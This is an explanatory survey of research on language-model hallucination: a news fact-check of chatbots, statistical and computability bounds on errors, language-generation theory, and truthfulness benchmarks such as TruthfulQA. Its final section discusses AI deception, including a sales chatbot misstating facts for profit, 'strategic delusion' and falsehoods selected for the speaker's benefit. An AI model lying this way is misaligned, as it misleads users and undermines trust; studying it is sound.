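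Some answers did change, however. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report on the findings, names the chatbots as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. When Full Fact asked when England had last won a major football trophy, several of them answered 2025 on some days and 2022 on others. The correct answer was 2025, when the women's team won its latest European title. This looks like misused knowledge, since the same chatbots gave the right answer on other days. DeepSeek's statement on 15 September that Keir Starmer was prime minister looks more like missing knowledge, because Andy Burnham had taken over in July.

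In another error, which fits neither description, Gemini had recent figures but combined them wrongly. On 4 August, it reported that 12,210 migrants had reached Britain in small boats in the first half of 2026. Full Fact worked out that Gemini had subtracted July's 2,316 arrivals from the total up to 1 August, 14,526. The subtraction was correct, but the result still included the arrivals on 1 August.

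Repeating a question over ten weeks also makes it hard to tell why an answer changed. It may have changed because of sampling, because the chatbot found a different web page, or because the company updated the model. Laboratory tests keep these causes separate. The facts can change too, so a chatbot that always gave the same answer about the prime minister would have gone from right to wrong in July. To isolate sampling, an evaluator would have to ask each question many times on the same day, with the same model and the same sources.

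## Statistical theories of why errors must occur

Statistical theories address how many errors to expect from any model that learns to imitate text. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved that under certain assumptions a well-calibrated model makes up facts at a rate close to the share of facts that appear only once in its training data. The result holds for any kind of model, even if the training data contain no errors.

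### A simplified world of facts

In their framework, a source produces documents that each contain at most one statement, and it produces statement y with probability p(y). Facts are the statements with p(y) above zero, and every other plausible statement is a hallucination. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, point out that the theory has no other notion of truth. So if the source is Wikipedia, a true statement that Wikipedia omits counts as a hallucination.

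This definition resembles those that check answers against the training data, but it checks them against the source of that data rather than the sample the model saw. A statement the source could have produced counts as a fact even if the model never saw it.

The model trains on n documents drawn independently from the source, then generates statements without a prompt, producing each statement y with probability g(y). Its hallucination rate is the probability that a statement it generates is false.

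Kalai and Vempala's theory covers only arbitrary facts, which nobody could work out from other facts. One of their examples is that Alexa Wilkins ate a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. They see no statistical reason for models to get systematic facts wrong, such as that 572 is less than 120,523, which anyone who knows the rules of arithmetic can check. They also see no statistical reason for errors in summaries, because a program that could check a summary against its source could filter those errors out.

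### Missing mass and miscalibration

The missing mass is the probability that the next document from the source will state a fact that is absent from the training data. Nobody can observe it directly, but Alan Turing devised an estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953:

singleton rate = (number of facts that appear exactly once in training) / (number of training documents)

Suppose the source has a million equally likely facts and the model trains on 1.2 million documents. On average, about 361,000 facts will appear exactly once and 301,000 won't appear at all. The singleton rate is 361,000 / 1,200,000, or 30%, and the chance that the next document states an unseen fact is 301,000 / 1,000,000, also 30%. The estimate works because a sample with many one-off facts probably comes from a source with many more still to find. (Kalai and Vempala call these one-off facts "monofacts".)

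To measure miscalibration, they group together the statements to which the model gives the same probability. With p(B) for the source's total probability for a group B, and |B| for the number of statements in it,

Mis(g, p) = ½ Σ |p(B)/|B| − g(y)|

where the sum runs over all statements y, and B is the group that contains y. A model is perfectly calibrated if its probability for each group equals the source's average probability for the statements in that group. In practice, they group statements with similar probabilities as well as identical ones.

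A perfectly calibrated model can still hallucinate. In this example, only statements A and B appeared in training:

| Statement | Source | Calibrated model | Overconfident model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, true, seen | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| B, true, seen | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| C, true, unseen | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| D, false, unseen | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| **Miscalibration** | | 0 | 0.2 |
| **Hallucination rate** | | 20% | 10% |

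The missing mass is 40%. The calibrated model gives 40% of its probability to unseen statements, but it can't distinguish C, which is true, from D, which is false, so it gives 20% to each. The overconfident model hallucinates less because it sticks to statements it has seen. If there were a million false statements like D for every true one like C, nearly all of the calibrated model's 40% would go to falsehoods.

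### The lower bound

The theorem turns this reasoning into a bound. For any training method, with at least 99% probability,

hallucination rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − 300 × |F|/|H| − 7/√n

where |F| is the number of facts and |H| the number of possible hallucinations. The last term allows for sampling error in Turing's estimate. If the million facts in the earlier example are a random selection from a trillion possible statements, the third term is 0.0003 and the last is about 0.006. A perfectly calibrated model then hallucinates in at least 29% of its statements.

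The third term is small only if facts are rare among plausible statements. If half of all plausible statements were true, a model could make one up and often be right. Facts seem rare in the sandwich example, since there are far more lunches that Alexa Wilkins might have eaten than ones she did.

The other main assumption, regularity, has two parts. After training, every unseen statement must be equally likely to be true, and the source must be expected to produce each one equally often. This prevents the model from guessing well. The assumption fails if Wilkins eats the same lunch every day, because the model could then learn the habit and predict meals it had never read about. Kalai and Vempala also prove a version in which some unseen statements can be up to r times as likely as the average, which multiplies the third term by r. If only the first part of the assumption holds, the third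 term is multiplied by n. In the example, this would raise it from 0.0003 to 360 and make the bound useless.

Kalai and Vempala also show that their bound could not be much higher in general. They describe a program that usually repeats its training facts but, with probability equal to the singleton rate, picks an unseen statement at random. This program is almost perfectly calibrated and hallucinates no more often than the singleton rate.

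The bound also applies separately to each type of fact, and for some types it predicts few errors. Most books and articles appear many times online, including in catalogues and on their authors' websites, so the singleton rate for references should be low. Kalai and Vempala therefore conclude that invented references, one of the best-known kinds of hallucination, need another explanation, such as a model's limited capacity to store facts.

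### Turning a generator into a classifier

Kalai and colleagues later derived a more general bound, which also covers prompts, by comparing the writing of valid text with the easier task of recognising it. The argument without prompts has four steps:

1. Divide all plausible strings of text into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. The model's error rate, err, is the probability that it writes something in E.
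2. Set a test called Is-It-Valid. Half of its items come from the training text, which is assumed to be valid, and the other half are errors chosen uniformly at random.
3. Use the model as a classifier. If it would write a string with probability above 1/|E|, the classifier marks the string valid, and otherwise it marks it an error.
4. Relate the classifier's share of wrong answers, err_IIV, to the model's own error rate:

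err ≥ 2 × err_IIV − |V|/|E| − δ

Here δ is the difference between the total probability the model assigns to strings above the threshold and those strings' share of the training text. With prompts, |V| becomes the largest number of valid replies to any prompt, and |E| becomes the smallest number of wrong replies to any prompt.

The proof treats the classifier's two kinds of mistake separately. The first is accepting errors as valid. Each accepted error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model generates it with probability above 1/|E|, more than twice as much. The second is rejecting valid strings. If the rejected valid strings make up a share b of the training text, they account for b/2 of the test, and the model must give at least b − δ of its probability to strings below the threshold. At most |V|/|E| of that can go to valid strings, because there are only |V| of them and none gets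 more than 1/|E|, so at least b − δ − |V|/|E| goes to errors.

Suppose a model has to name a birthday it has never seen and can't abstain. One date is valid and the other 364 are errors. If the model gives every date a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, the classifier rejects them all. It is right about every error and wrong about the valid date, so err_IIV is 1/2. Since δ is zero, the bound on the error rate is 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

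Now suppose the model always answers 3 July, which is wrong. Its error rate is 100%, but δ is 1 and the bound falls to zero. High miscalibration therefore removes the guarantee that a model will make errors but doesn't make it accurate.

The reduction also covers errors unrelated to rare facts. A trigram model, an older type of language model, predicts each word from the previous two. Kalai and colleagues give such a model two prompts, "She lost it and was completely out of" and the same sentence beginning with "He". Its prediction depends only on the words "out of" in both cases, so it can't reliably choose between "her mind" and "his mind". If the two prompts are equally common, it is wrong at least half the time, however much text it has trained on.

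### Why pretraining keeps the calibration term small

Pretraining minimises cross-entropy loss, the average of −log g(x) over the training text. The loss is low when the model gives that text high probability. Suppose the strings above the threshold make up 70% of the training text, but the model gives them only 60% of its probability. A developer could lower the loss by raising all their probabilities by the same factor and scaling the others down. Kalai and colleagues show that δ, here 0.1, is exactly the rate at which the loss changes when this adjustment begins. If training has reached a point where small adjustments no longer lower the loss, and the model is flexible enough to make this one, δ must be close to zero.

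This is a modest requirement, since δ compares only two totals, one on each side of a single threshold. Even a model that gave every string the same probability would have a δ of zero. The argument also gives a reason to expect a low δ without measuring it, which is useful because Kalai and Vempala's miscalibration measure is impractical to compute for many models.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, apply similar reasoning to the meaning of answers. If a model is right only 60% of the time when it gives one answer a 70% probability, lowering that probability would reduce the loss, so pretraining should correct the mismatch. They proved only part of this explanation, but tested it on models with 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. They grouped sampled answers by meaning, as in the semantic entropy method, but took the share in the largest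 group as the model's confidence.

Pretrained models that answered in a word or a sentence were well calibrated on four sets of questions. Post-trained models generally weren't, and neither were pretrained models that reasoned before answering. Nakkiran and colleagues suggest that a model can adjust its confidence only if it can predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to reach each answer, which a long calculation makes difficult.

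### The birthday example

Kalai and colleagues illustrate their theory with birthdays. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. In the full theorem, each person's birthday is random and independent of everyone else's, and the training text may sometimes answer "I don't know". With sr for the singleton rate, N for the number of training examples and |E| for the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, the following holds with at least 99% probability:

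err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

With 364 wrong dates per person and 100 million examples, this gives a minimum error rate of 0.200 − 0.005 − 0.015 − δ, or 18% for a well-calibrated model. With a million examples, the minimum falls to about 8% because the third term is much larger. Kalai and colleagues also describe a perfectly calibrated program whose error rate would very probably be at most 20.1% with 100 million examples.

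The 20% singleton rate is a share of training examples, not of people. Suppose eight of ten training examples give Einstein's birthday, and the other two give the birthdays of two people who appear once each. Two of the three people are singletons, but the singleton rate is 2/10, or 20%. The error rate likewise applies to questions asked in the same proportions as in the training text, where most would be about Einstein. A test that asked about each person equally often could produce a much higher error rate.

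The predicted errors can all be about people who never appeared. This is true of the program with the 20.1% limit, which memorises every birthday it has seen. The number of people who appeared once matters because it indicates how many never appeared.

Allowing a model to answer "I don't know" doesn't remove these errors if the model remains calibrated. The program in the proof abstains exactly as often as the source does. People seldom write that they don't know someone's birthday, so a model that imitates their writing will seldom write it either.

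### Innovation instead of calibration

Das and Srivastava show that giving up calibration isn't enough to avoid hallucination in Kalai and Vempala's framework. They define a model's innovation rate as g(U), the probability it gives to the set U of statements absent from the training data.

Every model that hallucinates also innovates, because the training data contain only facts, so any false statement must be new. For the converse, suppose the source has at most K facts and all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Each unseen statement then has at most a K/|U| chance of being true. A model that gives any unseen statement a nonzero probability therefore hallucinates with probability at least 1 − K/|U|. In the example of a million facts among a trillion statements, this is about 99.9999%.

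They also bound the rate. With at least 99% probability,

hallucination rate ≥ g(U) × (1 − 100K/|U|)

which in the example means that at least 99.99% of what the model innovates is false. This needs only the first part of the regularity assumption, and training on more documents doesn't weaken it as long as the model still innovates.

A second bound holds with the higher probability 1 − K/|U|, but guarantees a hallucination rate of only g(U)/(K + 1). If the model spreads its probability over many unseen statements, it puts most of it on falsehoods because facts are rare. If it concentrates on a few, those are almost certainly false. With a million facts (K = 1,000,000), however, the guaranteed rate is only about a millionth of the innovation rate g(U).

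The same factor appears when Das and Srivastava connect innovation back to missing mass without the second part of the regularity assumption. With a missing mass of 30%, the guaranteed hallucination rate in the example is about 0.00003%. This result shows that hallucination is possible under weaker assumptions, but gives almost no information about how common it is. The bound based on the innovation rate is much more informative, and a developer with access to the training data can estimate that rate directly by counting new statements.

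Das and Srivastava's experiments support the connection only in simple settings. They trained n-gram models, which predict each word from the few before it, on 2,350 customer reviews. The share of generated texts that were new closely matched the share that human and AI judges rejected. But the judges decided whether each text was, or could be, a review, so they were detecting nonsense more than false claims. In a second experiment, on made-up biographical records, every new record was false and the two rates were equal. They acknowledge that this was expected, because the records had no pattern from which a model could infer a new fact.

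### Why the bounds cover only base models

Kalai and Vempala warn that their result does not mean hallucination is inevitable. Kalai and colleagues give a simple counterexample, a program that never hallucinates. It uses a database of questions and answers and a calculator to do things like give the chemical symbol for gold or add 3 and 8, and it answers "I don't know" to everything else.

The theorems allow for this program because it is badly calibrated. It produces "I don't know" far more often than the phrase appears in ordinary text, and it assigns zero probability to most of the sentences that people write. In Das and Srivastava's terms, it doesn't innovate with arbitrary facts. It would be useless for predicting text, which is the purpose of pretraining.

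The bounds therefore apply to base models, which have only been pretrained. Post-training can teach a model to abstain more often than it would by imitating its training text. The lower bound then no longer guarantees errors, although benchmarks that reward guessing may still encourage them. These theorems alone are not enough to predict the hallucination rate of ChatGPT or Claude, even with a complete list of the facts in the model's training data.

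Das and Srivastava suggest accounting for search by treating the retrieved documents as additions to the training data, so that a model innovates only when it goes beyond both the original data and those documents. On this view, search reduces hallucination if it leads the model to innovate less, but a model that still adds its own details will make errors.

### Tests with controlled training data

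Developers rarely publish their training data, so researchers have tested the theory on small models whose data they control. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) trained bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it, on 10,000 film records. Each record listed two actors, a title, a director, a genre and a year. Miao and Kearns varied how often records repeated. As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose from about 0% to about 50%. A false-record rate this far below the singleton rate is consistent with the bound because miscalibration also rose.

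They then made some models overconfident on purpose by giving extra weight to a small part of the training data. In some cases, counting about 6% of the records an extra time halved the hallucination rate, as expected if the model stayed closer to its training data.

Miao and Kearns also fine-tuned four older language models on invented biographies. They trained the smallest, T5-Small, on data with a singleton rate of about 28% and repeated 5% of the examples ten times late in training. Hallucination fell by roughly 40%, while accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same. But late repetition increased hallucination in both versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Repetition at the start of training reduced it by 8% to 10%. The theorem is consistent with both outcomes, since miscalibration lowers the minimum hallucination rate but a model can still hallucinate more than the minimum.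 Developers therefore can't use the theorem to predict which intervention will work. Miao and Kearns also warn that a model might start inserting the repeated facts where they don't belong.

### True statements that nobody has written

Under the regularity assumption, a model can hardly ever discover anything. In the example with a trillion statements, an unseen statement has about a 1 in 3 million chance of being true, and no training method can improve on that. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) consider this unrealistic for science, where some untested ideas are much more plausible than others. They note that AI models contributed in 2026 to a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known problem in algebra. Kalai and Vempala could reply that mathematics is systematic and so outside their theory.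 Uzunoglu and colleagues think that discoveries often fit neither category, because scientists start from plausible guesses.

They add a "frontier" of candidate statements, each with a probability between α and β of being true. Among the candidates a model proposes, the expected ratio of discoveries to hallucinations lies between α/(1 − α) and β/(1 − β). If every candidate has a 50% chance of being true, the model makes one discovery per hallucination on average, and at 10% it makes one for every nine. α and β are hard to estimate in practice.

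To test the idea, they trained two open models, gpt-oss-20b and gemma-3-12b, to propose chemical formulas for materials with given properties and DNA edits with given effects. Within each task, the training sets were the same size but had different singleton rates. For materials, a singleton was a combination of elements that appeared only once, which is broader than the single statement in the original theory. A model made a discovery if it produced exactly the right formula or edit for an example it hadn't seen.

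Both models made more discoveries as the singleton rate rose. When gpt-oss-20b had to propose unseen materials from the same database as its training examples, it also hallucinated more. In a further test on new materials, the researchers put it through the second stage of training three or five times instead of once. Its calibration then worsened as the singleton rate rose, and its discoveries no longer increased.

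## Impossibility results from computability and language learning

Kalai and Vempala's bounds apply only to well-calibrated models, so they don't cover a lookup table that answers "I don't know" to any question it doesn't contain. In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) set out to prove a limit that applies to every program. Their proof uses computability theory, the study of what programs can compute, rather than probability.

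### Mismatch with a computable function

In their framework, a ground-truth function f gives exactly one correct output f(s) for every input s, and some program can compute it. A model h trains on a stream of correct pairs (s, f(s)) for as long as its developers like. With h[i] for the model after i training examples, h hallucinates with respect to f if

for every i, there is an input s for which h[i](s) ≠ f(s)

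In other words, the model gets at least one answer wrong at every stage of training. Hallucination here is a property of the whole model rather than a single answer, so a model that is right on all but one of infinitely many inputs still hallucinates.

Xu and colleagues prove that for every model there is a computable function on which it hallucinates. They build the function from the models' own answers, using Georg Cantor's diagonal argument. They put every model at every stage of training into one list, then write down each entry's answer to each input. In this made-up example, the answers are numbers:

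| | s0 | s1 | s2 | s3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry 0 | **4** | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| Entry 1 | 2 | **7** | 6 | 3 |
| Entry 2 | 5 | 0 | **5** | 7 |
| Entry 3 | 1 | 8 | 2 | **6** |
| First function | 5 | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| Second function | 5 | 9 | 7 | 8 |

The first function adds 1 to each number on the diagonal. It therefore differs from entry 0 on s0, from entry 1 on s1, and so on, which means every entry gets at least one input wrong. A program can compute the function by running entry i on input i and adding 1.

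Entry 0 makes only one error, which might be negligible, and is right on the other three inputs. The second function makes every entry wrong on infinitely many inputs. For each input, it takes the largest answer from the entries up to that point and adds 1. Entry 0 is then wrong on every input, and entry 1 is wrong from s1 onwards.

This works for any list of models that a program can generate. No program can list all the computable functions that always give an answer, so Xu and colleagues prove the general theorem for each model separately, and another model may correctly compute the function that the first one gets wrong.

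They conclude that nobody can eliminate hallucination in the real world, because their formal world is part of it. This step is weak because the function is made by altering a model's answers and needn't have anything to do with real-world facts such as birthdays or court cases. They are more careful in their discussion, where they state that a model that answers unseen questions will hallucinate "in some formal world".

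They also name specific problems that certain models can't solve. One is listing every string of length n made from two letters. There are 2^n of these strings, or about a million when n is 20, so a model whose running time grows as a polynomial in n can't list them all once n is large enough.

### Infinitely many errors with negligible probability

*Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) first strengthens the negative result. It allows each input to have several acceptable answers, and shows that there is one standard of acceptable answers under which every computable model fails on infinitely many inputs. No program can compute acceptable answers under this standard for every input, because that program would itself count as a language model that is never wrong, which the result rules out.

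They then ask how likely a user is to meet one of the errors. With F(s) for the set of acceptable answers to s, and S for an input drawn at random from those that people send, the hallucination probability is

HP(h) = Pr(h(S) is not in F(S))

Suzuki and colleagues prove that a suitable training method can bring this probability as close to zero as we like, for any standard and any distribution of inputs. The method needs enough training examples, drawn from the same distribution as the users' inputs and paired with acceptable answers.

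The two results can both hold because an infinite set of inputs can have a tiny total probability. Suppose people send input 1 half the time, input 2 a quarter of the time, and in general input i with probability 1/2^i. A program that has memorised acceptable answers to the first 20 inputs may be wrong on all the others, but their total probability is 1/2^20, or less than one in a million. The negative theorem still applies to this program, because the standard is built so that the model in position k on the list fails from input k onwards, and this program comes somewhere after position 20.

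*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) uses a similar theorem about infinitely many errors to conclude that hallucination is "pervasive rather than exceptional". That doesn't follow, because people may rarely send the inputs that cause those errors.

The positive theorem is of little practical use either. Its proof relies on a program that memorises its training data and returns an empty reply to anything new. There are about 206 trillion strings of ten characters made from 26 letters and a space, and the training data may need to include most of the likely ones. Suzuki and colleagues show that, without assumptions about the structure of language, every training method needs enormous amounts of data in the worst case. They conclude that when hallucinations cause practical problems, the cause is the data or the algorithm, including its computing limits. This is a good answer to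 the diagonal argument, but it doesn't show that anyone could collect enough data.

### Abstaining from questions that have answers

Xu and colleagues remark that a model that never answers never hallucinates, but their formal definition counts "I don't know" as a hallucination unless it is the correct output, f(s). In *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, Imamura (2026) counts only wrong definite answers as hallucinations, then asks how many questions a program can answer without hallucinating.

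A standard set of axioms for arithmetic proves some statements, refutes others and leaves the rest undecided. A program could search for a proof or a refutation, but on undecided statements it would search forever. In one example, Imamura shows that a program that always replies "yes", "no" or "abstain" can't say yes to every provable statement and no to every refutable one. If it makes no errors, it has to abstain on infinitely many statements that do have a proof or refutation, because a lookup table could supply any finite number of missing answers.

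In arithmetic with addition alone, a program can in principle decide whether each statement is true. But Xu and colleagues point out that this can take doubly exponential time, so a model with a tighter time limit would still fail on some statements.

### Generating valid text from examples

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, reach a much more positive result by changing the task. Their model only has to produce new valid strings when given examples of valid ones, rather than answer questions.

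A "language" here is any infinite set of strings. An adversary secretly chooses one from a known list of candidates, which may be infinite, and reveals its strings one at a time in any order. After each example, the generator outputs a string that it hasn't been shown. It gets no feedback on whether that string belongs to the chosen language. It succeeds if, after some finite number of steps, all its outputs belong to the language.

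Trying the candidates in order doesn't work. Suppose the first candidate is the set of all positive integers, but the true language contains only the even ones. No example will contradict the first candidate, so the generator might keep producing odd numbers forever.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan avoid this by preferring smaller sets. At step t, their generator takes the first t candidates and discards any that the examples contradict. A remaining candidate is critical if every remaining candidate before it on the list contains it, and the generator draws its output from the last critical one. If the first three candidates are the positive integers, the even numbers and the multiples of 4, and the examples so far are 4, 8 and 16, it outputs 12, which is valid under all three candidates. If the next example is 6, it discards the multiples of 4.

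After enough examples, the true language becomes critical and stays critical. Any critical candidate further down the list is then a subset of it, so the output is valid even if the generator has picked the wrong candidate. The method works for every list of infinite languages, although E. Mark Gold showed in 1967 that identifying the true language is impossible in general. But if the list is infinite, nobody can tell in advance when the errors will stop.

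This result is compatible with the diagonal argument because the generator can output any valid string, whereas a model in Xu and colleagues' framework has to answer every input.

### The trade-off between validity and breadth

A model that only outputs "I am a language model" never hallucinates. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) uses this example to explain why it also requires breadth, meaning that a generator must eventually be able to produce every valid string it hasn't seen.

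A simple example shows why validity and breadth conflict. Suppose the candidates are the set of all integers and, for each integer a, the set of integers from a upwards. The adversary reveals 0, 1, 2 and so on. The true language might contain nothing below 0, so a valid generator must eventually stop producing negative numbers. Once it does, the adversary reveals −1 and continues with larger numbers until the generator rules out everything below −1, then reveals −2. Repeating this forever reveals every integer, so the true language is the set of all integers, but the generator has wrongly excluded valid numbers infinitely often.

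Kalavasis and colleagues prove that the conflict arises for every collection of languages in which identification is impossible. Their theorem covers a broad class of generators, including any that writes one token at a time. If the generator also receives examples labelled as invalid, it can achieve both goals for any countable collection, meaning one whose languages can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The researchers suggest that feedback in post-training may reduce hallucinations by providing such examples.

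Under their strict definition of validity, a generator fails if it could output even one invalid string, however improbable. *PAC Learning to Sample* (2026) instead measures the share of a generator's output probability that falls outside the true language, which is closer to the rates that benchmarks report.

The conflict also eases if a generator need not cover everything. Kleinberg and Wei (2026), in *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation*, describe their earlier work, which ranked the strings of a language and measured how much of the ranking a generator covered. Some generator can always become valid and still cover half. It can't guarantee more, because the adversary can reveal the other half first. But a generator that covers half the ranking on average can still leave large gaps. For some lists of candidate languages, every valid generator leaves arbitrarily large regions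 almost empty, much as a chatbot might write fluently on most subjects but neglect a few.

Allowing a few errors can also increase breadth. *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation* (Ganju, McVoy and colleagues, 2026) gives each string a deadline, with earlier deadlines for more plausible strings. For some lists, a generator that eventually stops hallucinating can't be guaranteed to produce any fixed share of the language on time, however generous the deadlines. If it may keep hallucinating at a rate that shrinks towards zero, it can produce half of the language on time, as long as the deadlines grow faster than linearly with rank.

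### A hierarchy of hallucination rates

Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, allow a generator to keep making errors forever and limit only its hallucination rate, the long-run share of its outputs that are errors. For every rate β above 0 and up to 1, they construct a collection of languages for which a generator can achieve a hallucination rate of β but no lower.

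Requiring an error rate of zero is a weaker condition than requiring a finite number of errors. One example is a tree in which every node has two branches below it and a node at depth d holds d strings. Each language consists of all the strings along one endless path down the tree. Once the adversary reveals one string from a node, the generator can safely output the others. It has to guess the next branch only when the adversary has revealed all of them, and the adversary can always take the other branch. The generator can therefore keep making errors forever, but they become rarer because deeper nodes hold more strings.

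The errors therefore never stop, but they become rarer because deeper nodes hold more strings. The first 100 nodes on a path hold 5,050 strings, so after 5,050 examples the generator has made at most 100 errors, or 2%. After 500,500 examples, it has made at most 1,000, or 0.2%.

At the other extreme, every generator fails on the collection of all infinite sets of positive integers. The adversary always names a number larger than any that either side has mentioned, so no output is ever valid.

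The hierarchy exists only for uncountable collections, which are too large to put in a list, because Kleinberg and Mullainathan's method handles every countable one with finitely many errors. The languages that computer programs can recognise form a countable collection, so the hierarchy doesn't set a minimum hallucination rate for chatbots. The rate also counts steps instead of distinct strings, so a generator can lower it by repeating a correct string that the adversary hasn't revealed. Panigrahi and colleagues therefore prove a second hierarchy for generators that may not repeat strings.

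### Practical consequences

These definitions cover much more than what people usually call hallucination. If f gives "Fish." as the answer to a question about sharks, the reply "A shark is a fish" is a hallucination under Xu and colleagues' definition. Kalavasis and colleagues say in a footnote that miscalculations and errors copied from training data aren't hallucinations, but their formal definition counts every string outside the true language as one. The definitions also don't distinguish a confident falsehood from a hedged one. Plausibility matters a little more in the framework of Kleinberg and Mullainathan, who compare hallucinations to early errors that fit some candidate language but not the true one.

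Xu and colleagues advise against letting models make safety-critical decisions without external aids or human control. That may be good advice, but the diagonal argument is poor support for it. The argument applies to every program that always answers, including a pocket calculator's, so we can't use it to determine which programs are safe to use. Measured error rates are better evidence of that.

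They also exempt models that can consult a database, because the database may supply facts about f that the training examples didn't. This helps with questions the database covers. But a model combined with a fixed database and a calculator is still a computable program, so the same construction produces another function that it gets wrong.

The results on specific problems are more useful. If a task takes exponential time, a developer can predict that a model with a polynomial time limit will fail on large cases, and give it a different tool or have it abstain. The work on breadth also gives evaluators a reason to report how much a model can say alongside how often it is wrong, since a model that only outputs "I am a language model" would get a perfect score on error rate alone.

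## Truthfulness, honesty and indifference to truth

An error rate measures how often a model's statements are false, but not whether the model was mistaken or said the opposite of what it believes. Suppose a shop's chatbot tells a customer that a camera is waterproof when it isn't. The model may have learned a wrong fact. It may have learned the right fact but state the opposite because that helps the sale. Or it may produce whatever sounds persuasive, whether or not it's true. Researchers define these cases separately, and they disagree about whether an evaluator needs to know what the model believes.

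### Truthfulness without beliefs

Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, define truthfulness by what a system says and honesty by how its words relate to its beliefs. For every statement S:

Truthful: if the system states S, then S is true

Honest: if the system states S, then it believes S

"Truthful AI" (Evans et al., 2021) recommends truthfulness rather than honesty as the standard for AI, mainly because truthfulness is easier to check. There is no agreed method for reading a system's beliefs, and a developer who wanted a dishonest product could make it too opaque for anyone to tell. Honesty is also hard to assign in a network of systems. Similarly, if a company's spokesperson sincerely repeats something that other staff know to be false, the company has arguably lied although the spokesperson hasn't.

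Rewarding honesty can also lead a model to false beliefs. If training rewards the shop's chatbot both for calling the camera waterproof and for saying only what it believes, the chatbot can do both by coming to believe that the camera is waterproof. Evans and colleagues call this strategic delusion, and it leaves the customer no better off.

They redefine "lie" for the same reason. A human lie is usually a statement that the speaker disbelieves but intends others to believe. They define an AI "lie" as a false statement strongly selected for the speaker's benefit, with little or no selection for truth. A chatbot trained only to maximise sales could lie in this sense even if it had no beliefs.

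No system can avoid every falsehood, so the proposed standard covers only negligent ones. A statement is a negligent falsehood if it passes two tests:

1. It is unacceptably likely to be false, given everything the evaluators know, including facts that emerged later.
2. AI systems of the time could feasibly have recognised this from the information available.

The second test ignores how capable the system itself is, since companies could otherwise escape blame by deploying weak ones. One way to apply the tests is to have human evaluators and a group of benchmark AI systems each score a statement's accuracy from 0 to 1, and to call the statement negligent if both scores fall below a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.3 and a sales system claims that a hat blocks almost all ultraviolet light, when it blocks only one kind. If the evaluators give the claim 0.05 and the benchmark systems give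 it 0.1, it is negligent. If only a later laboratory test revealed the flaw, the benchmark systems might give the claim 0.8, and it would not be negligent.

This standard deliberately leaves out true statements that mislead, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its risks. Evans and colleagues suggest that users ask follow-up questions, for example whether an independent auditor would judge the conversation misleading. A false "no" would be a negligent falsehood. This extends the standard to some misleading conversations, but it protects only people who are suspicious enough to ask.

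### Who decides what is true

A truthfulness standard needs someone to judge the statements. On disputed questions, Evans and colleagues would penalise overconfidence rather than choose a side. Saying without qualification that a high minimum wage doesn't reduce employment could count as negligent, but the same claim would pass if the system added that many people read the evidence differently. They would even let a system say that the Earth seems flat to it, as long as it added that almost every scientist disagrees.

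The rule reduces the damage from a wrong official verdict, but someone still has to decide which questions are settled enough to answer plainly, and that decision is open to political pressure. Evans and colleagues mention the Ministry of Truth in *Nineteen Eighty-Four* and describe a less dramatic route to a similar result. A government could appoint sympathetic judges whose early rulings become precedents. If developers then train later judging systems on those rulings, the original bias could last for decades.

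To prevent this, Evans and colleagues want evaluators to rely on evidence instead of precedent and to reopen old judgements. They also consider having several evaluation bodies, or a decentralised one modelled on Wikipedia or prediction markets. Having several bodies makes it harder for one group to control all the verdicts, but easier for some group to capture one of the bodies. Evaluation also gets harder as AI improves. In 2021 a panel of human experts could outperform AI on almost any question, but Evans and colleagues expected this to change. Once a system understands a subject better than its evaluators, the evaluators must either reject claims they can't verify or accept them on trust.

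### Questions built on misconceptions

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), the best-known test of truthfulness, avoids most of these disputes by covering popular errors that reliable sources have already corrected. It contains 817 questions in 38 categories that some people would answer wrongly because of a misconception. The test targets imitative falsehoods, which are false statements that a model produces because they are common in its training text. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest version of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, answered only that you smash a mirror, while the largest answered that you would have seven years of bad luck.

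An answer is truthful under their definition if it asserts nothing false. "No comment" therefore counts as truthful, and a model that always gave that reply would score 100%. To expose this strategy, people also rated whether each answer was informative, meaning that it reduced the uncertainty raised by the question. (Benchmarks that penalise errors deal with abstention differently.) The results for the best model, the largest GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, and for one person with internet access were:

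| Answers | Best model | Person |
|---|---|---|
| True | 58% | 94% |
| True and informative | 21% | 87% |
| False and informative | 42% | 6% |

Nearly two-thirds of the model's true answers were therefore uninformative.

Larger models were generally less truthful. The largest GPT-Neo/J model, for example, was 17% less truthful than one sixty times smaller. This fits the idea of imitative falsehoods, since a model that imitates human text better should also imitate its errors better. Question selection could have contributed, because Lin and colleagues discarded questions that the largest GPT-3 consistently answered correctly. But the same trend appeared in other model families, and larger models did better on control questions that kept the wording pattern but didn't involve a misconception. Larger models also gave more informative answers, so part of their lower truthfulness score came from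 saying more.

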